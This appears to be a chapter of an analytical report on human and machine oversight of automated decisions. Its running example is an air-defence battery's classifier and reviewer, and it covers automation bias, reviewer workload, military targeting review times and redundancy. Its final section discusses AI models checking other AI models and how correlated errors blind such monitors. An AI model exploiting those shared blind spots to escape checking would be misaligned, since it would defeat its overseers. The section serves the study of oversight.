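### Experiments with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task much like the battery reviewer's, deciding whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and some or all of the aircraft's features obscured. After answering, most saw a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser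 as either extensively tested or still in training, and randomised whether its recommendation was right.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI and that further knowledge corrects this. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by only about 1.7 percentage points.

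These figures are weaker evidence of automation bias than they seem, because a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so taking advice was often sensible. They also had no long run of correct advice to make them complacent. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft. That may be true of general attitudes to AI, but trained personnel should be much better than chance at the task and so have more reason to trust their own judgement.

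People can make too little effort to check an AI and still give its answer too little weight. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, but they also responded to the predictions less than they should have. They did so mainly because they were overconfident in their own reading of the evidence, and to a lesser extent because they doubted the AI. In the battery, such a reviewer might glance at a track and then overrule a correct flag.

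People may also correct a machine's individual errors without recognising the systematic fault behind them. In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), 260 people chose job candidates online with the help of a scoring algorithm, which was racially biased for some participants. When asked directly, about 60% of those participants said they had not noticed a bias. Yet the group with the biased version changed more of the algorithm's scores than the group with the unbiased version. Hiring is far from air defence, but the battery's reviewer might similarly reject several flagged geese and never report that the classifier has started to flag geese.

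### Is complacency just another name for a missed failure?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even an operator who divides their attention perfectly among several displays will sometimes be looking at the wrong one when a failure occurs. To show complacency, a researcher must work out how often an ideal observer would check the displays and show that the operator checked less often.

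Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made the related complaint in 2004 that investigators call an operator complacent for missing something, then use complacency to explain the miss. That explanation is circular, and no evidence could refute it.

Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of NASA's database of aviation incidents, which found a probable failure of vigilance in 77% of the cases where over-reliance on automation was suspected. This is weak evidence that one causes the other, because anyone who already suspects over-reliance is likely to see poor vigilance in the same report.

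Even a tireless reviewer in the battery would miss some hostile objects for lack of time. Suppose the reviewer can also see unflagged tracks. On a quiet day, reviewing the flags takes about 21 seconds of every minute, which leaves enough time to check 57% of the unflagged tracks. Some hostile objects will be among the 43% that go unchecked. A researcher who counted only missed objects would wrongly call this reviewer complacent.

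Checking as much as possible may not be the right standard either, because checking takes time and attention. Let *p* be the chance that the machine is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals the error, *H* the harm avoided by finding it and *C* the loss from making the check. A check is worth making when *p* × *d* × *H* is greater than *C*. For an unflagged track, *p* is 1 in 77. If the reviewer would recognise a hostile object 70% of the time, the harm avoided must be more than 110 times the loss from spending 15 seconds of attention. The harm is clearly that large if the drone carries explosives and is heading for a barracks, but it may not be if the drone carries only a small camera.

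Researchers who defend the concept have responded by measuring where people look. Merritt and colleagues review eye-tracking studies in which operators who missed the automation's failures had looked less at the display of the automated process. Two teams moved that display to the centre of the screen, but this did not eliminate complacency, which suggests the problem is people's attention and not just where they look. Other studies found that people look at the raw information less often when they use automation than when they work by hand.

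This answers the charge of circularity, because a researcher can observe infrequent checking before any failure happens. It does not fully answer Moray and Inagaki's objection, because looking less often at a reliable machine may be the right thing to do. Parasuraman and Manzey accept that shifting attention to manual tasks can be rational.

Simulated process plants allow a better test of how thoroughly operators check an automated aid. When the aid diagnoses a leaking valve, an engineer can list the readings that would confirm or refute the diagnosis, and researchers can count how many of them an operator opens before acting. An operator who opens too few to rule out other faults has checked incompletely, even if the aid was right. But a complete check may take longer than the risk justifies.

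A designer can avoid much of this dispute by setting a checking rate in advance. The battery's commander might require the reviewer to examine half of all unflagged tracks on a quiet day. By that standard, a reviewer would be complacent for examining only a tenth of them, but not for missing a drone after examining half. People could still argue about the figure, but they could do so before anything went wrong. Recording what reviewers examine would also test for complacency more directly than a questionnaire about their attitudes.

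### What reduces the problem, and at what cost

For rare faults that need a quick response, Bainbridge proposed artificial assistance, including "alarms on alarms" if necessary. But each extra alarm is another reliable machine that people may stop checking. *The ironies of human factors* extends this worry to the field's main remedies of training, procedures, design and automation, any of which can make the problem worse. The table compares five remedies aimed at the individual operator.

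| Remedy | Evidence of effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Practising with failures | Fewer omission errors after practice with missed alarms, but no fewer commission errors | Simulator time for each type of failure |
| Varying the machine's reliability | Less complacency than with constant high reliability | A worse machine and less trust in it |
| Returning control to the operator at intervals | Less complacency | More manual work |
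| Showing how certain the machine is | Less effort on cases where it is confident | Less scrutiny of confident errors |
| Requiring a judgement before showing the machine's answer | Not established by the experiments described here | More time per decision |

Some of the evidence for practising with failures comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, in which Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people operate a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults that set off no alarm, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the missed alarms were less complacent about alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors, but they were no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses and no less likely to follow a wrong one.

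With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the battery's trainers should not assume that practice at spotting drones the system overlooked will prepare a reviewer to catch a helicopter it wrongly flagged. They should stage both kinds of error and repeat the exercises. Bainbridge pointed out that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, so the most reliable systems, which give operators little practice at correcting them, may need the most training.

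Varying reliability is harder to recommend outside a laboratory, since nobody would deliberately make an air defence classifier worse. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if its failure rate were artificially raised. The battery could instead insert simulated tracks into the reviewer's queue, with the gun locked so that it cannot fire at them. With the improved classifier, adding one false test flag for every ten flags from the classifier would raise the share of wrong flags from one in 25 to about one in eight. The reviewer would have 10% more flags to check. The system should identify each test after the reviewer has answered, so that reviewers do not blame the classifier for errors it did not make. It should also stop the tests during a raid.

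Returning control to operators from time to time has better support. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes its preventive effect as empirically well understood and presents a computational model that reproduces it. Operators may even welcome it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. But the battery's reviewer could take over only part of the sky, covering at most four new tracks a minute. Even on a quiet day, the whole sky would bring six new tracks a minute, which would need 90 seconds of review.

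Showing people how certain the machine is can help them focus on the cases that need checking. Merritt and colleagues note that complacency is more likely when an aid does not explain its behaviour. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. This makes sense if confidence is a good guide to accuracy and mistakes do little harm. In the battery, the policy would mean firing without human approval at objects the classifier confidently flagged as threats. The classifier could confidently mistake a new type of civilian drone for a threat, and nobody would check before the battery fired.

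Requiring people to judge first might reduce automation bias, because they have to look for evidence before they know the machine's answer. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment does not test this, since all their participants judged first and no comparison group saw the advice first. Judging first also adds work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

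The remedy is also hard to apply to the battery, because the reviewer knows that the classifier has flagged every track in the queue. To conceal this, the designers would have to mix in unflagged tracks. Adding one for each flagged track would increase the reviewer's work on a quiet day from 21 to 41 seconds a minute, which is manageable. The reviewer would also see about 30% of the unflagged tracks and might spot a hostile object that the classifier had missed. In a raid, the same rule would create nearly three and a half minutes of review work every minute.

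## How many decisions one person can supervise in the time available

Even without extra tracks to check, a raid defeats the battery's reviewer, because each flag takes 15 seconds to review and a new one arrives about every nine. Trying harder does not help. A person controls an outcome only if they can step in before it becomes final:

*N* + *Q* + *U* + *D* + *L* + *A* ≤ *T*

- *N* is the time the person takes to notice that something needs attention.
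- *Q* is the time it waits while they finish other work.
- *U* is the time they need to understand the situation.
- *D* is the time they need to decide.
- *L* is the communication delay, counting both the data on its way to the person and the command on its way back.
- *A* is the time the machine takes to carry out the command.
- *T* is the time from the event until nobody can change the outcome.

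For the battery, *T* is 40 seconds, and *U* and *D* together take 15 seconds per flag, so a single flag leaves 25 seconds for everything else. If three flags appear at once, the reviewer finishes the third after 45 seconds, which is too late even if the link and the gun add no delay. Communication delay hardly matters when the reviewer sits beside the radar. A satellite link with a one-second delay each way adds two seconds, and if the enemy jams it, the reviewer's decision can't reach the gun however much time is available.

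The same inequality applies whether the person approves or vetoes. The average review time is a poor guide to whether it holds, because many reviews can miss the deadline even when the average meets it. A designer would do better to require that, say, 95% of flags be reviewed by the deadline at a stated arrival rate.

### How many machines one person can attend to

Robotics researchers have studied the similar problem of how many robots one operator can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect tolerance, which describes how a robot's performance declines after its user stops paying attention to it. The neglect time (*NT*) is how long an unattended robot stays above a chosen minimum acceptable performance. The interaction time (*IT*) is how long a person needs to bring the robot's performance back up.

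Each robot therefore goes through a cycle that lasts *NT* + *IT*, and it occupies the operator for *IT* of that. Its share of the operator's attention is *IT* / (*NT* + *IT*). The number of robots that would take up all of the operator's attention, which Olsen and Goodrich call the fan-out, is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT* / *IT* + 1

If each robot runs alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help, one operator can handle five robots, which is a fan-out of five. The operator is always helping one robot while the other four run by themselves, and never rests.

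Neither time is easy to measure. Researchers can measure neglect time by giving a robot random goals and timing how long it makes progress, but users who distrust a robot step in sooner than they need to. A slower robot also has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to run into an obstacle. Interaction time is even harder to measure because it is mostly thinking, and nobody can see when a person is thinking about a particular robot. It also grows with the number of robots, because the operator has to pick the one that most needs help and then work out what has happened to it. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that this second step limits fan-out most. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) add in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the model leaves out false alarms, which are a large part of the battery reviewer's work.

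The formula also assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected this by adding waiting time (*WT*):

fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

Waiting time includes time when the operator is busy with another robot and time when the operator hasn't noticed that a robot needs help. If the robot in the example waits 15 seconds on average, fan-out drops from five to three. The formula counts waiting as if it used up the operator's attention, which isn't literally true. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as a cautious upper limit, not a prediction.

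Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, tested the idea by each supervising four simulated drones attacking air defences. Including the waits cut the estimated capacity by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The smallest cut, 36%, came in a version where the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

The waiting times are more informative than the percentages. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed their problem, 35 seconds in a queue, and 82 seconds while the operator worked on the problem. The first of these, *N* in the inequality, was by far the largest. One version of the software warned operators of upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, and its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people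 used each version, so the exact figures mean little. The battery also announces each flag, which should make noticing much quicker, but nothing alerts the operator when the classifier misses a hostile object or starts to go wrong.

### How busy is too busy

Utilisation, the share of working time that a person spends on the task, is a simpler measure. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies, one of them by Cummings, in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. A fan-out of five assumes an operator who is busy 100% of the time. At 70%, the same operator could manage three robots. The 70% figure is a rule of thumb from particular simulations. Utilisation also does not measure how hard the work is, which is one reason researchers use workload questionnaires as well.

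Queueing theory gives a separate reason to keep a reviewer well below full use. Suppose flags arrive at random and each takes exactly 15 seconds to review. If the reviewer is busy 35% of the time, the average flag waits about 4 seconds before review. At 70% the wait is about 18 seconds, and at 90% it is 68. The battery can allow a wait of at most 25 seconds, so the 70% rule fits it fairly well, though only by coincidence. As far as queueing is concerned, a battery with a longer deadline could keep its reviewer busier.

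On a quiet day, the battery's flags take up 35% of one reviewer's time, so that person could in principle cover a second base. A raid brings 104 seconds of review every minute, which would keep two reviewers busy 86% of the time each, or three reviewers 58% of the time each. If the reviewers share one queue, the average wait is about 22 seconds with two of them and about 2 seconds with three. Two reviewers therefore have enough total time to handle a raid, but many of their approvals would arrive too late.

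The 70% limit also lowers the point at which an overloaded reviewer would switch from approval to veto. One person can handle four flags a minute at full capacity but only 2.8 at 70%. If the switch is set at 2.8, the faulty classifier described earlier would trigger it without a raid, because it produces 3.5 flags a minute on a quiet day.

### Fitting a raid into the time

The base can add reviewers, shorten the reviews, let one approval cover several objects, or replace approval with a veto. The table applies these options to a raid. The six-second review and the groups of four are additions to the example.

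| Arrangement | How busy each reviewer is | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 15 seconds a flag | 173% | Many hostile objects get through |
| Two reviewers | 86% | Many approvals still come too late |
| Three reviewers | 58% | Idle staff on quiet days |
| One reviewer, 6 seconds a flag | 69% | Less evidence behind each answer |
| One reviewer, groups of four flags, 20 seconds a group | 58% | Wrong flags inside an approved group |
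| One reviewer with a veto | 100% | 42% of flags lead to shots without review |

Extra staff protect the quality of review best, but they are expensive. Filling one post around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, so three posts need about 13. On a quiet day each of the three reviewers would be busy less than 12% of the time, and people also make mistakes when they have too little to do. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people watched between three and nine simulated self-driving vehicles and passed any that needed help to a separate operator. They did best with five to seven and could cope with nine for a short time. Those with only three tended to micromanage and called for manual control when the vehicle did not need it. An idle reviewer at the battery might start to refuse correct flags. Keeping two of the three on other duties nearby would help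 if they can reach their screens and understand the situation before the raid is over.

Shorter reviews cost nothing to introduce, but they reduce reviewers' accuracy. The battery's designers would have to measure by how much, testing reviewers at 6, 10 and 15 seconds. If a six-second review stopped 20% of wrong flags, compared with 70% for a full-length review, the battery would engage 3.2 harmless objects per 100 tracks instead of 1.2. That is not much better than the 4 it would engage with no reviewer.

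Group approval makes sense when the objects belong together, such as twenty drones flying in formation, but works badly when they merely happen to be close to each other. If one flag in six is wrong and errors are independent, a group of four has a 52% chance of containing at least one harmless object. Approving an area goes further, because nobody looks at the individual flags. An officer might declare that anything the classifier flags in the northern sector is a target for the next ten minutes. This could be acceptable over an empty sea, where the officer knows what is likely to be there, but much less so near an airport.

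A veto keeps the base defended, but the reviewer sees only 58% of flags before the battery fires, or 23% with the faulty classifier. For a base that can't staff three reviewers, a reasonable compromise is to let officers approve groups or areas where they have good reason to expect no harmless traffic, and review the rest individually. None of these figures accounts for a rule requiring two people to approve each shot, which would double the work.

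### Ethical neglect tolerance

In a NATO workshop report on meaningful human control, the human factors researcher Miller suggested measuring "ethical neglect tolerance", which could help decide whether to approve an area for two minutes, ten or sixty. Roboticists use "neglect tolerance" to mean how long a machine can go unattended before it does its job badly. Ethical neglect tolerance is how long it can go unattended before its behaviour becomes morally unacceptable, which may be a very different length of time. For example, a battery that shoots down every drone and an occasional helicopter could be doing its job well while behaving unacceptably.

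The battery can serve as an example of how to calculate a limit on unattended operation. Suppose that it fires on every object its classifier flags, that one in 1,000 harmless objects is an aircraft with people on board, and that the classifier wrongly flags 5% of these aircraft, the same rate as for other harmless objects. An unattended battery would fire on a crewed aircraft about once every 69 hours of quiet-day traffic, or once every 14 hours of raid traffic. If commanders accept a 1% chance of such an event in each unattended period, they can leave the battery unattended for about 42 minutes on a quiet day and 8 minutes in a raid. With the faulty classifier, the limit in a raid is 50 seconds.

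Each of those inputs is hard to get. Someone has to decide which outcomes count as unacceptable and what chance of them to tolerate, and there is no agreed answer to either question. Testers have to measure the classifier's error rate on crewed aircraft separately, because they can't infer much about helicopters from its error rate on birds. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than one crewed aircraft in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 trials without an error. They would also need to know how often crewed aircraft enter the area during a war, and how likely the classifier is to develop a fault nobody has seen before. They can't sample future battles the way roboticists can put a robot in random places and time its progress.

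The measure is still useful because it makes a commander who authorises ten unattended minutes state the assumptions that would make them safe. It shouldn't be the only test, because a short neglect time achieves little if the person returning to the screen cannot tell what has changed. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the later NATO research group regards meaningful human control as part of a complex system of people and technology, not as a simple attribute.

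### Reported review times in targeting

The best-known figure for how long people spend reviewing an AI-supported target is 20 seconds, and it comes from one unnamed source. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that the Israeli army allegedly used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. According to the article, as quoted by Longreads (2024), the source normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male, and said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". Fortune (2024), which could not verify the accounts, reported officers as saying that the list at one point held up to 37,000 people and that the army knew the system was only 90% accurate. Checking that a target is male would catch some of those errors, but not cases where the system had marked a civilian man as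 a militant.

The Israeli military denied this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives, that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts", and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it also told the Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. Both accounts could be true, because the military described analysts' orders and the source described what one person did. In the quoted statements, the military does not specify how long verification takes.

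If the account is accurate, a deadline like the battery's does not obviously explain the haste. Analysts do not have to review people on a list within 40 seconds, although a strike on someone whose location is known may be urgent. An Israeli intelligence source had earlier said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. But spending 15 minutes on each of 37,000 names would take 9,250 hours, or about 46 analysts working 40-hour weeks for five weeks. A proper investigation may take far longer, but staffing and priorities probably mattered at least as much as time pressure. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* offers similar explanations for the reported haste: automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and tired analysts.

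The American war on Iran in 2026 is better documented in that official and institutional counts of strikes exist, but those counts don't show how long each review took. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month with the help of the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that American strikes settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that such targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

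The pace alone does not prove the warning right, though it may be. At 500 targets a day, spending a full hour reviewing each would require about 30 people on duty at any time, each busy 70% of the time. Maven had over 20,000 users by May 2025, according to Newsbeast's *ΗΠΑ και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article that draws on the Financial Times. Many of them presumably do other work, but the American military could clearly find 30 reviewers.

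In an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets in the second Gulf War took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours a day, they spent an average of about five minutes on each target. Sankar was promoting his company's product. He was also describing planning, so other people may have spent longer checking the results.

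Newsbeast also reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of the American agency that analyses satellite imagery, set a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour to select or dismiss targets. If reviewers spend 70% of their time on decisions, that would take 8 people at 20 seconds a decision and 119 people at five minutes. To tell which pace a military's reviewers work at, an outsider would need to know how many were on duty, how long each one had a target's file open, and how many targets they turned down.

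## Redundant machines and the failures they share

A base that cannot staff enough reviewers might buy another machine instead. If each of two radars fails once in 100 demands, and they fail independently, both will fail together once in 10,000. Often they do not fail independently, because they share a power supply, run the same software or meet the same bad weather.

### The arithmetic of independent backups

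Engineers call each complete path from sensor to action a channel. In the table, each channel fails to act with probability *p* = 1/100, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Probability that the system fails to act | With *p* = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | *p* | 1 in 100 |
| Parallel: either of two can act | *p*² | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both of two must agree | 2*p* − *p*² | About 1 in 50 |
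| Two of three must agree | 3*p*² − 2*p*³ | About 1 in 3,400 |
| Standby: a spare takes over | *p*(*s* + *p* − *sp*) | About 1 in 5,000 |

A two-out-of-three vote fails if two or more channels fail. Exactly two fail with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), because there are three possible pairs, and all three fail with probability *p*³. The table gives the sum. A standby channel stays off until the main one fails, which reduces wear, but something has to detect the failure and switch to the standby. In the table, this step is assumed to fail with probability *s*, also 1 in 100.

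Many safety devices sit idle, so a fault can stay hidden until the next test. If a channel develops hidden faults at a rate λ and technicians test it at intervals of τ, the chance that it is faulty at time *t* after a test is about λ*t*, which averages λτ/2. For two parallel channels tested together, the chance that both are faulty is (λ*t*)², which averages (λτ)²/3, the term the safety consultancy exida uses for the independent part of the failure probability. If each channel is faulty 1% of the time on average, both are faulty 1 time in 7,500, rather than the 1 in 10,000 given by multiplying the averages, because both are most likely to be faulty just before the test. Testing one channel halfway between the other's tests lowers the chance to 1 in 12,000 without new equipment.

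### Missed actions and wrong actions

A channel can fail to act when it should or act when it should not, and an arrangement that prevents one of these errors tends to add more of the other. Suppose the battery gets one or two more classifiers, each as accurate as the original, and all the classifiers make errors independently. The table shows the errors per 100 tracks before human review.

| Arrangement | Hostile objects not flagged | Harmless objects flagged |
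|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Either of two can flag | 0.05 | 7.8 |
| Both of two must agree | 1.95 | 0.2 |
| Two of three must agree | 0.15 | 0.6 |

Letting either classifier flag a track suits a base where missed drones are the main concern, but in a raid it would raise the reviewer's load from 6.9 to 8.3 flags a minute. Requiring both to agree almost eliminates wrong flags but nearly doubles the misses. A two-out-of-three vote reduces both errors but requires a third classifier.

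Requiring redundant machines to agree before acting works best where the system can stop safely. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. A stopped train is usually safe, but a battery that holds its fire under attack is not, so its designers have to decide whether they would rather risk firing wrongly or failing to fire.

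### The beta factor

Engineers commonly allow for common-cause failures with the beta factor, *β*, which is the share of a channel's failures that also disable the other channels. The probability that two parallel channels both fail is then approximately

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* at 1 in 100 and *β* at 10%, the shared part is 0.001 and the independent part is 0.009², or 0.000081. The channels fail together about once in 930 demands, more than ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

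Over 90% of that probability comes from the shared part. A third parallel channel would therefore improve the figure only to about once in 1,000, whereas halving *β* would improve it to about once in 1,700. The designers would gain more from giving the second channel its own power supply than from adding a third. *β* matters more than any other number in the calculation, but it also depends most on judgement, because double failures are usually too rare to count. Engineers estimate it with a checklist that covers matters such as physical separation and differences in design.

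When every channel must work, raising *β* lowers the system's calculated failure probability. In exida's example of a system that needs all four of its devices, four that fail together cause fewer breakdowns than four that fail at different times. If the battery's two classifiers must agree, shared errors slightly reduce the number of missed drones. But a *β* of 10% also raises the number of wrong flags, which the agreement requirement was meant to prevent, from 0.2 to about 0.56 per 100 tracks.

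### From a tolerable risk to an amount of redundancy

The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, uses this arithmetic to decide how much redundancy is enough. Designers estimate how often harm would occur without a safety function and decide how often they can tolerate it. Dividing the tolerable rate by the unprotected rate gives the highest acceptable probability that the function fails on demand. The standard groups these targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that face a demand no more than about once a year, the ranges are:

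| Level | Acceptable probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose the battery has an interlock that stops the gun from firing towards the base's own barracks. Without the interlock, the gun would fire towards them once every five years, and the commanders will tolerate this once in 10,000 years. The interlock may therefore fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which is in the SIL 3 range. A single channel that fails once in 100 demands is 20 times too unreliable. Two such channels, either of which can block the gun, would easily meet the target if they were independent, but they miss it with a *β* of 10%. The designers must either reduce *β* to about 4%, perhaps by using two different kinds of position sensor, or buy more reliable channels.

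If the commanders tolerated the accident once in 1,000 years, the interlock would need only SIL 2, and the original pair would be enough. The calculation shows the consequences of their choice, but it cannot determine what risk they should accept.

The chip maker Analog Devices explains that, to comply with any level, a function must meet the failure target, be free of design errors and have a minimum hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of hardware faults it can survive. The minimum tolerance guards against too much trust in reliability claims, and can require a second channel even where the calculation suggests that one would be enough.

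### Programs that make the same mistakes

Two copies of the same program do not protect against a design error, because both contain the error and fail at the same time. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system selects each answer by a vote among the programs' outputs.

Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

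Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such coincidences. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Students from both universities had made the same mistakes, such as forgetting that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees.

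One explanation, which Eckhardt and Lee developed mathematically, is that some cases are harder than others, so even programs written separately tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose 2% of cases are hard, and each program fails on half of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails once in 100 cases. If the programs fail independently within the hard cases, two of them fail together once in 200 cases, compared with once in 10,000 if their failures were independent across all cases.

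Knight and Leveson tested only one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. The researchers said voting might still help, though less than it would if the programs failed independently. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they complained that supporters of N-version programming had misdescribed their work.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish whether redundant programs fail together rarely enough for the most demanding systems. To show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours, testers would need roughly three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a joint failure.

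AI coding agents have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used them to repeat the 1986 experiment. The 48 programs that passed the entry tests came from five agent systems and were written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, while 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical error about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

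Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131. The benefit came largely from outvoting a few bad programs, and voting did little about the errors that many programs shared. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times, but at the 95th percentile single programs failed 429 times and trios 419 times.

### One AI model checking another

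Using a second AI model to check the first also depends on the two making different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

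Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote could have produced the right answer to those. Calculations from the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on about 2.3%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that checking models two at a time can understate how often all of them fail.

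A formula from survey statistics converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of models and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 2.6. When all nine models agreed, their answer matched that of most of the 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, far less often than if the models had been independent. The annotators were themselves often divided, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

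A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested AI judges on product data, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. But a panel can also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it. Weaker models that share errors can outvote a better one.

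*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the beta factor to an AI auditor and the AI system it audits. If both miss some faults for the same reason, adding more auditors of the same kind will not catch those faults. For an auditor from the same model family, the paper uses a *β* of 90%, which is assumed rather than measured. If the battery's two classifiers had the same *β*, letting either one flag a track would reduce missed hostile objects from 1 to 0.9 per 100 tracks, compared with 0.05 if their errors were independent.

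Designers can measure the overlap between the two models' failures by giving the checker a set of the first model's known mistakes, mixed with correct outputs, and counting how many of the mistakes it catches. The checker's overall accuracy does not measure this overlap, because a checker could classify 95% of all tracks correctly and still miss most of the hostile objects that the first model misses.

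Using a different model or programming language in each channel may not prevent a shared failure if both channels start from the same mistaken definition. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two checks on a satellite catalogue that used different languages and data structures. The checks agreed on seven published counts, but three of those counts were wrong because both checks relied on the same misreading of the catalogue's status codes. The battery's classifiers could likewise agree on a wrong answer if both had learned from images in which a type of civilian drone was labelled as hostile.

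### The 737 Max and its assumed backup

MCAS, the automated function behind the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, could push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). The aircraft had two sensors that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on one without comparing it to the other, so a single false reading was enough to trigger it.

Boeing's safety assessment also assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unintended activation. America's National Transportation Safety Board criticised that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It noted that the accident pilots had not responded as Boeing had assumed, and that federal guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions. The crews faced several alarms and alerts at once, and Boeing had not adequately considered how these would affect their response.

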